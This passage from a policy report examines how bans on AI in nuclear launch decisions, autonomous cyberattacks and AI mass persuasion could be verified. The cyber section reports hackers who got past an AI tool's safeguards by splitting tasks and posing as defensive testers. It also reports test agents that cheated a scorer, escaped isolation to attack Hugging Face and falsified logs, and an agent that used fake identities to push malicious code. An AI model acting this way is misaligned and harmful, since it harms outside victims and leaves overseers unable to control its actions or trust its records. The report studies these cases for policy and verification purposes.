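Inspectors played a leading part in two of these seven disclosures, in Iraq and Syria, where they had access that only a military defeat or a change of government made possible. Their earlier work also helped. In Iraq, supplier records had already undermined the official story before Hussein Kamel fled. In Syria, the new government learned what to look for from the OPCW's list of unresolved questions. Inspectors who cannot find a hidden weapon can still establish that a declaration is false, which can matter a great deal when circumstances change.

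The inspections may also have worked best as a deterrent. A government that considered making chemical weapons after 1997 but dropped the idea for fear of exposure would not appear in the table. Secrecy also forces a violator to work on a smaller scale, buy through front companies and do without open testing. The 70 or so munitions found in Syria so far are few compared with the stockpile of around 1,200 tons that the country gave up, but this comparison is provisional because 19 issues remain unresolved and dozens of sites have not been visited. France's representative told the Security Council in June that the discovery was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden program.

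Destroying a stockpile also prevents attacks even if no violator is caught. The sarin removed from Syria in 2014 could not kill people in 2017, however much the government had kept back. Under a ban on use alone, Syria could legally have kept the entire stock, and outsiders would have had no grounds to object until the next attack.

The ban on use applies even to governments that inspectors cannot check. Egypt and North Korea have never joined the Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it, so the OPCW has no right to inspect their factories. If any of them used gas in a war, it would still be breaking a customary rule that binds all states, and the UN Secretary-General could send investigators to the site of the attack if whoever controlled the area let them in.

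## AI in nuclear launch decisions

A government could breach a ban on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch just by changing software and standing orders inside its own command system. Other states might not get any evidence of the breach until a nuclear crisis, if ever. A gas attack is easier to confirm because it leaves victims and residue that investigators can examine.

### What governments have promised

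The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The promise covers the information that reaches the president as well as the decision itself. Britain and France made a similar pledge that year. In December 2024 Congress put a looser version of the US promise into law, under which AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

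In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, as reported in Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024). This was China's first such commitment. China had resisted nuclear talks for months beforehand, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The wording does not define "control" or "decision", and the two governments set up no procedure for checking compliance.

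A year later, non-nuclear states tried to go further with a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

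The United States, Britain, France and China declined to support a text close to their own pledges. This does not show that they plan to automate launch decisions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a general hostility to international control of AI. American diplomats had complained that a companion resolution, which mainly arranged more talks on military AI, could lead to a "global governance regime".

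The latest commitment came from President Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but at least in Bessent's paraphrase, it is a weaker requirement than human control, since an officer who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it would count as involved.

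Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration's other points concerned fuel, UN reform and international courts, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi, Putin pledge nuclear-risk talks, UN reform* (2026).

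### From a sensor to a launch order

The American command chain is the best documented. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket within about a minute of launch, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. The two systems work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to cause errors in both. Duty officers in Colorado judge whether the attack is real and report how confident they are.

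If the threat looks serious, the president joins a conference call with senior commanders, who describe the attack and a set of prepared responses. Only the president can order a launch, and nobody on the call has a veto. The president confirms his identity with a code, and a command center sends a short encrypted message to the launch crews. They check it against codes in their safes, and two officers turn their keys together.

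A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and perhaps half that or less from a submarine near the coast. Once officers have assessed the warning, the president may have only six to ten minutes to decide. This shortage of time makes AI attractive to the military. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help commanders decide faster but must never make the decision for them.

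Governments publish few details, so the middle column of the table lists uses that officials and analysts have described, some of which are still only planned.

| Step | Uses of AI, current or planned | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Separating missile launches from fires, sunlight and other signals | No |
| Warning assessment | Combining data and estimating the chance that an attack is real | Only if the estimate could trigger a launch without a human decision |
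| Advice to the leader | Predicting an enemy's moves and comparing responses | No, unless the leader's approval became a formality |
| Decision | None that any government admits | Yes |
| Transmission of orders | Routing messages and defending networks against intruders | Only if the AI could issue a valid order itself |

The ban therefore applies mainly to the decision, but an earlier step can matter just as much. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as launches.

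If an AI had been doing Petrov's job and had confirmed the alarm, the Soviet leadership would still have made the final decision. The 2024 statement would arguably permit that arrangement, but the American promise of 2022 would not, because it requires a human to take part in the actions that inform the decision.

### Why a breach would be hard to observe

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider rules based on the observable behavior of AI systems, such as how robotic ships act near other vessels. They judge that this approach would fail for nuclear command because an adversary probably could not observe restrictions on the use of AI in it.

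Few governments would let foreign inspectors examine their nuclear launch systems, since an enemy who knew how launch orders travel could try to block or forge them. Even inspectors with full access would have trouble telling whether a program advised the officers or gave the orders, because the bunkers, cables and screens could look the same in both cases.

Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could update its software after the inspectors left, which is much quicker than building another missile. They discuss devices that would alert inspectors to any change, and chips with the approved code built in permanently. But they warn that an innocent update just before a conflict could set off an alert and convince other states that someone was cheating. In a nuclear crisis, such an alert could make a launch more likely.

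Inspectors would also have to judge how much the humans in the system were really deciding. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide before they fired. A British inquiry found that their training had emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system. Humans formally controlled the weapon throughout, and a president with six minutes to decide and a high-confidence computer assessment might be in much the same position.

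Attribution would be easy, because a country's nuclear command system can hardly belong to anyone else. The other probabilities in the deterrence condition are probably very low. Suppose outsiders had a 5% chance of learning that a government had given AI a larger role, a 30% chance of then proving that this crossed the line, and a 95% chance of attribution. With these illustrative numbers, *p* is about 0.014, so the penalty would have to exceed 70 times the violator's gain, compared with 7.5 times for the hidden chemical weapons factory.

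Detecting a breach in time would be even harder, because it might become visible only when the system recommended or ordered a launch. Even then, the survivors would know which country had fired but might never find out whether a person had made the decision.

### Perimeter

Long before modern AI, the Soviet Union built something close to what the ban is meant to prevent. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation. In 1974 engineers in Leningrad began work on a backup called Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand. Its command rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The military tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service in January 1985.

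The fullest account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter. According to him, a small crew in a deep bunker could fire the command rockets only under three conditions:

- The leadership had given permission in advance, during a crisis.
- The crew had lost contact with the leadership.
- Sensors for light, shock and radiation showed that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

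Perimeter automated sensing and the delivery of launch orders, but the crew still had to decide whether to fire the command rockets. Yarynich said the Soviet leadership had considered a version with no crew and rejected it. Some other former officials described a mode that could launch without anyone's approval, so it is still not entirely certain how much the system could do by itself.

Perimeter became publicly known in October 1993, almost nine years after it entered service and after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command and former missile launch officer, described it in the *New York Times*. As with Novichok, the information came from insiders, in this case people who had worked on Soviet command systems. Foreign radars and satellites could have tracked a command rocket's test flight, but they could not have shown who had the authority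 to fire it, or whether a person had to fire it at all.

The 2024 statement would probably permit the version of Perimeter with a crew. It would probably prohibit the version without one, but only if "human control" covers simple electronics as well as AI. A ban on AI alone would miss a crude automatic trigger, which could be at least as dangerous. The General Assembly avoids this gap by demanding human control over all nuclear command systems. Russia says that Perimeter is still on duty but has not explained how the current version works.

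### Whether leaders would keep the decision anyway

Arguably, this ban hardly needs verification. Leaders like to keep control of their most powerful weapons, and a system that might start a nuclear war by mistake threatens the government that owns it. The gain from a breach in the deterrence condition would then be zero or negative, so the ban could hold even if *p* were close to zero. Even Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, an enthusiast for military AI who ran the Pentagon's AI center, said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use it.

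The reply is weakest for a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate. If enemy missiles could destroy its leaders and communications within minutes, an automatic response might look like the only way to deter the attack. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that states with this fear are more likely to accept risky forms of autonomy. The same year, two American defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider its own AI-based system with responses chosen in advance, because new missiles were leaving presidents too little time.

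North Korea has publicly gone further toward automatic nuclear launch than any other state. Under a law it adopted in September 2022, its forces would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered their command system. Outsiders do not know whether this refers to a machine or to officers with standing orders. The government had good reason to announce the policy, since a threat of automatic retaliation deters only if the enemy knows about it.

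States can also guard against a surprise attack without handing the decision to AI. They can put missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, and give officers advance authority to launch. President Eisenhower allowed some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Each British prime minister writes letters for the commanders of the missile submarines to open if an attack destroys the government. These alternatives make automation less useful, but a dictator who worries about a coup may trust software more than his own generals.

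Perimeter partly supports the reply. Soviet leaders strongly feared a first strike and had a working backup system, yet by Yarynich's account they still insisted on a human crew. They may have done so partly because they distrusted the machinery. A government with much more capable AI might trust it more, and other states would have no way of knowing that the government no longer insisted on a human crew.

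Self-interest also discourages leaders only from handing over the final decision. A leader who would never give up the power to launch might still accept an AI that filters warnings, estimates the enemy's intentions and ranks the options. Each addition would look like an improvement, but after enough of them the leader might have little left to decide. A breach seems more likely to happen this way than through a deliberate handover.

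### Ways to create some evidence

The General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that put human control into practice and to inform other countries how they do so. A published doctrine proves little by itself, but it is more useful if it includes a specific rule, such as that no message can launch a missile unless two officers close a mechanical switch that software cannot bypass. Officials who knew of a violation could then report exactly which rule was broken. Inspectors could also examine a switch more easily than a neural network, although a hidden bypass would remain possible.

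Exchanges between militaries could test whether such claims are consistent. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that either country share its assessment of particular AI systems and their risks so that the other can comment on or correct it. Officers could also work through an imaginary false alarm together and explain who would check it and when. They would prepare their answers, but contradictions in those answers over several years could reveal that something had changed, much as inconsistencies exposed Syria's false declaration.

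Governments now have at least a starting point for talks on this issue. In September Trump and Xi set up a channel for discussing the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange planned for November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen would also include Russia. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly that the AI channel will cover nuclear command.

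Reports of false alarms would give outsiders evidence of how the humans in the chain behave when a computer is wrong. Such reporting has some precedent. In 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American warning system had produced 147 false alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war.

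A modern version could require states to say whether an AI had raised the alarm, who had rejected it and how long that took. If people regularly overruled the system, this would be some evidence that they were still exercising judgment. But governments could leave out embarrassing cases, and a full account would show an enemy how to fool their sensors. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint center in Moscow where their officers would share missile launch data and resolve false alarms together, but it never opened.

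## Autonomous cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens on somebody else's computers, so the victim has at least a chance of noticing it, whereas a government can give AI a larger role in its nuclear command without any outsider knowing. Several attacks by AI agents are already public. It is harder to show who was responsible for an attack and whether a person or an AI was making the decisions.

### Three possible lines

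A cyber red line could forbid using AI agents to attack, releasing offensive agents without adequate control, or building such agents at all. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests prohibiting the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", such as power grids and hospitals. At a minimum, the ban would cover mass password phishing that a novice could run with AI's help, attacks on well-defended infrastructure that an AI carries out from start to finish, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The last item would be hard to enforce against any one developer, because it depends on how quickly the rest of the industry repairs its software.

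The wording does not make clear what "uncontrolled" means. The term would presumably apply to a developer that published an offensive model for anyone to download, but not to one that offered the same model only through its own monitored servers. It is unclear whether the term applies to agents that escape from a laboratory.

A ban on building AI systems capable of autonomous cyberattacks would apply earlier than a ban on using them, and evidence of a breach would come mainly from tests of what a model can do. The campaign's organizers cite OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But companies want agents that find flaws in their software so that they can fix them, and an agent that is good at finding flaws is usually also good at breaking into systems.

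*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions where nobody develops the most advanced models. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

### What a victim can see

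Victims may notice damage, missing data, strange logins or malicious code. Their network records show where a connection came from, but attackers usually go through rented or hijacked machines in other countries. Attackers can also plant false clues in their code. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea included details typical of North Korean malware, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

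Ordinary programs have attacked at machine speed for decades, so speed suggests that an attack is automated but not that an AI is running it. An intruder that adapts to each obstacle across thousands of actions is better evidence of AI. Even then, the victim cannot see whether a person was approving the main steps every few hours.

Occasionally an attack's code shows that AI was used. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that contained prompts to a language model, which supplied the commands for the malware to run. The prompts proved that AI was involved, but a person had written them in advance.

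### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its AI programming tool. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

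The company estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as breaking into a network after scouting it, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

A ban limited to attacks without human decisions would not cover this campaign, and any state could comply with such a ban by having someone click "approve". A ban on attacks in which AI does most of the work would cover it, but enforcing that ban would require measuring how much of the work the AI did. In this case, the measurement came from Anthropic's records of how its customers used Claude.

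Those records also exposed the campaign. The hackers had divided their attacks into small tasks that looked innocent in isolation, and they told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, then spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts and notifying victims and the authorities. It doesn't mention any victim raising the alarm first. The victims had less evidence, because the hackers relied overwhelmingly on free tools that security testers commonly use.

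Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The company did not publish the evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. Other governments would need to see that evidence, or trust Anthropic, before acting on the accusation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, but it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they collaborated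 on ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intruder that had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish. It assumed that an attacker was directing the agents, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A victim can therefore sometimes identify an AI attack without the developer's help, but few victims know as much about AI as Hugging Face does, and even Hugging Face could not tell which model was involved.

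OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, according to the company's technical report. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

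The server name pointed Hugging Face to OpenAI, but it could also have meant that someone had hacked OpenAI first. The two companies' evidence matched, which showed that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

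Outsiders needed OpenAI's records to learn that no person had ordered the attack and to understand what it was for. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. But METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The records also contained much earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and others gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the same cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took the system offline and fixed the flaw they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. An inspector who saw the warnings in June could have stepped in before the attack,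 whereas Hugging Face could not see any evidence until July.

Inspectors can remain uncertain even with access to a developer's records. For METR's investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note saying so. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. These changes were small, but they meant that inspectors could not assume a log was accurate.

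### A government test that went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents.

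In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped.

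In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used program for compressing data. A contributor had put it there after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust, apparently with help from other invented identities. The maintainer saw suspicious code and pushy strangers, which could easily have been the work of people. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the backdoor.

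The three possible bans would treat these incidents differently.

| Incident | Ban on attacking with AI agents | Ban on uncontrolled release | Ban on building offensive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Breach by the hackers, if human approval of key steps is no defense | Probably no breach, since Anthropic monitored the model | Depends on the threshold |
| Hugging Face break-in | Probably no breach, since nobody ordered it | Breach only if an escape counts as a release | Probable breach by OpenAI |
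| AISI test | Probably no breach, since nobody ordered the attacks | Arguable, since AISI allowed internet access | Probable breach by the models' developers |

### The legal aftermath

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

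According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, two thirds of the incidents were unknown to the public.

The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants. The total could be far higher, because California courts can count each misleading statement to consumers as a separate violation.

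The European Union could impose larger fines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of the two companies may open in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A company with sales of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. The Anthropic case concerns a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to a Euronews story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the EU's AI Office demanded more information from both companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

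Even with good evidence, the investigations may fail because the law may not cover the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to them. Some argue that its research exemption covers such tests. An international ban with a similar exemption might not apply to either of the July incidents.

### If the attacker runs its own model

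In both the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face break-in, the best evidence came from the company that ran the model. A military or intelligence agency could run a model on its own computers, and no outside company would have records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models, which anyone can download, will soon be about as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

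Without Anthropic's records, the espionage campaign might have looked like some 30 unrelated attempts. A few victims would have found an intruder using common tools, and perhaps nobody would have connected the intrusions. Investigators could still look for reused servers, and intelligence agencies could break into the attacker's network. If the attacker rented its computers, their owner might know who paid for them, but not necessarily how they were used.

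The table applies the deterrence condition to these situations. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Detection | Identification | Attribution | *p* | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific ban, provider shares its records | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.50 | over 2 × gain |
| AI-specific ban, attacker runs its own model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.06 | over 16 × gain |
| Ban on attacks by any means, attacker runs its own model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.26 | over 4 × gain |

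A ban on attacks by any means would remove much of the difficulty, because investigators would not have to prove that an AI was in charge. That is probably the better rule for a state that attacks a hospital. But it would not stop a developer from releasing dangerous agents that no one has yet used.

Governments could try to preserve the providers' records by restricting downloadable models, but defenders use those models too. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI services, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines. In 2025, Claude had made the opposite error and misclassified hackers as defenders.

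### What states have promised, and how they assign blame

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. The General Assembly asked all members to be guided by them, and a group open to every member endorsed them again in 2021. Under these norms, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that violate international law by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure. They also should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for cyber operations that break international law.

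The norms do not mention AI, but they cover an attack on a power station whether a person or an agent carries it out. The words "intentionally" and "knowingly" are harder to apply. The American government apparently did not know that agents in an American company's laboratory were attacking Hugging Face, so it did not breach the norm about territory. The norms don't forbid spying, and the campaign that Anthropic reported probably breached none of them.

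The 2015 experts added that states should substantiate their accusations, and that tracing an attack to a country may not be enough to blame its government. The UN has no inspectorate to check such accusations. In 2017 Microsoft proposed an independent body to investigate major attacks and publish its evidence, but states did not create one. In 2025 they agreed to make their UN cyber talks permanent, but without an investigative body.

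Governments accuse one another individually or in groups. The United States took 25 days to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Britain and the United States took until February 2018 to blame the Russian military for NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Accusers often withhold their best evidence because it comes from inside the attacker's networks, and they would lose that access by publishing it.

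Human mistakes also help investigators. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian agents outside the headquarters of the OPCW, which had just analyzed the Salisbury poison. The Russians had equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network. One had a receipt for a taxi ride from a street beside a military intelligence barracks to a Moscow airport. An operation run mostly by AI would involve fewer people who could make such mistakes. But AI agents can make mistakes too, and OpenAI's left stolen credentials where investigators could find them.

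### Does public attribution deter?

The best evidence that it does comes from China. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies, and the following year it threatened sanctions. In September 2015 Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye then reported a sharp drop in intrusions by groups it linked to China.

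But the drop had begun about a year before the agreement, when Xi was reorganizing the military and fighting corruption. Some hackers may have become harder to detect. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

Russia and North Korea are harder cases for supporters of public attribution. In July 2018 the United States charged twelve Russian officers over the hacking of the 2016 election campaign. Two years later, investigators discovered that Russian spies had entered American government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea within five days, but the added penalty was small because the country was already under heavy sanctions, and it had little reason to give up such a profitable business.

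Supporters of public attribution reply that nobody can count the attacks it has prevented, and that naming an attacker warns other targets and gives allies a shared basis for sanctions. These points are fair, but past cases suggest that attribution changes a government's behavior mainly when it comes with a penalty the government wants to avoid. Courts can impose such a penalty on a company, so attribution is more useful against OpenAI than against North Korea.

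An accused government also has a new excuse, that its AI agents acted without orders. OpenAI could make this argument credibly because METR had read the transcripts, and Hugging Face's chief executive accepted that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A military is unlikely to let outsiders read its records. A red line could remove the excuse by making whoever runs an agent responsible for its attacks, whether or not anyone ordered them. Investigators would then have to trace an attack to the agent's operator, but not prove the operator's intent. Accidents would also count as breaches, so Britain would have had to answer for AISI's agents.

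## AI-enabled mass persuasion

People whose opinions a chatbot has changed tend to think they made up their own minds, whereas victims of a cyberattack usually learn that something is wrong. Even when the messages in a persuasion campaign are public, readers can rarely tell from the messages alone who wrote them, whether one operator controls a thousand accounts, or whether the campaign changed anyone's vote.

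### Two versions of the ban

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests prohibiting anyone from deploying AI systems whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" to "manipulate large populations simultaneously". Its examples are hyper-personalized disinformation and coordinated influence operations against elections and social stability. The ban requires both superhuman persuasion and mass manipulation, so a chatbot that misleads ten million people would not breach it if the chatbot were no more persuasive than a human expert.

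Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans selling or using AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers only techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

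According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), all these conditions must hold at once, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behavior and the harm. The table compares what an accuser would have to prove under each version.

| Element | Global Call | Article 5(1)(a) | Likely source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system did the persuading | Yes | Yes | AI company's records, watermarks |
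| Large scale | Yes | No, one victim can be enough | Social media platform's account data |
| Intent | Probably, since "manipulate" suggests a purpose | No, an effect is enough | Operator's instructions to the AI |
| Better than human experts | Yes | No | Controlled experiments |
| Altered behavior | Not stated | Yes, actual or likely | Experiments, studies of the people reached |
| Harm | Not stated | Yes, significant, actual or likely | Victims |

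The European rule is easier to enforce because it does not require intent. It even covers a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it to. Companies may change the rule when they pass it on to customers. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers not to use techniques "intended to" distort behavior, which is narrower than the law. It is broader than the law on harm, because it does not require the harm to be "significant".

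The harm requirement is the bigger obstacle to applying Article 5 to political persuasion. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and broader harm to society may compound these. A voter who switches candidates after a misleading conversation has not obviously suffered any of the four, so Article 5 applies much more clearly to a chatbot that defrauds pensioners than to one that campaigns for a candidate. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which could exclude an intelligence agency's operation. A year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

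### What the experiments found

Persuasive ability is the easiest element to prove, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or not. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. At least a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

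The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. An operator with modest computers could therefore do without a commercial AI service, so no outside company would have a record of what the operator did.

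A study in *Nature*, published the same day, looked at candidates instead of issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase persisted for a month. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, around four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

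*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared chatbots with a campaign video. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video. Part of the difference may be due to the extra time people spent with the chatbot. In the first experiment, the chatbots never refused the task.

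A chatbot's effect on people's opinions may not predict its effect on what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbots that changed the most opinions were not the ones that gathered the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. An authority enforcing Article 5, which requires a changed decision, therefore could not safely rely on a test of opinions.

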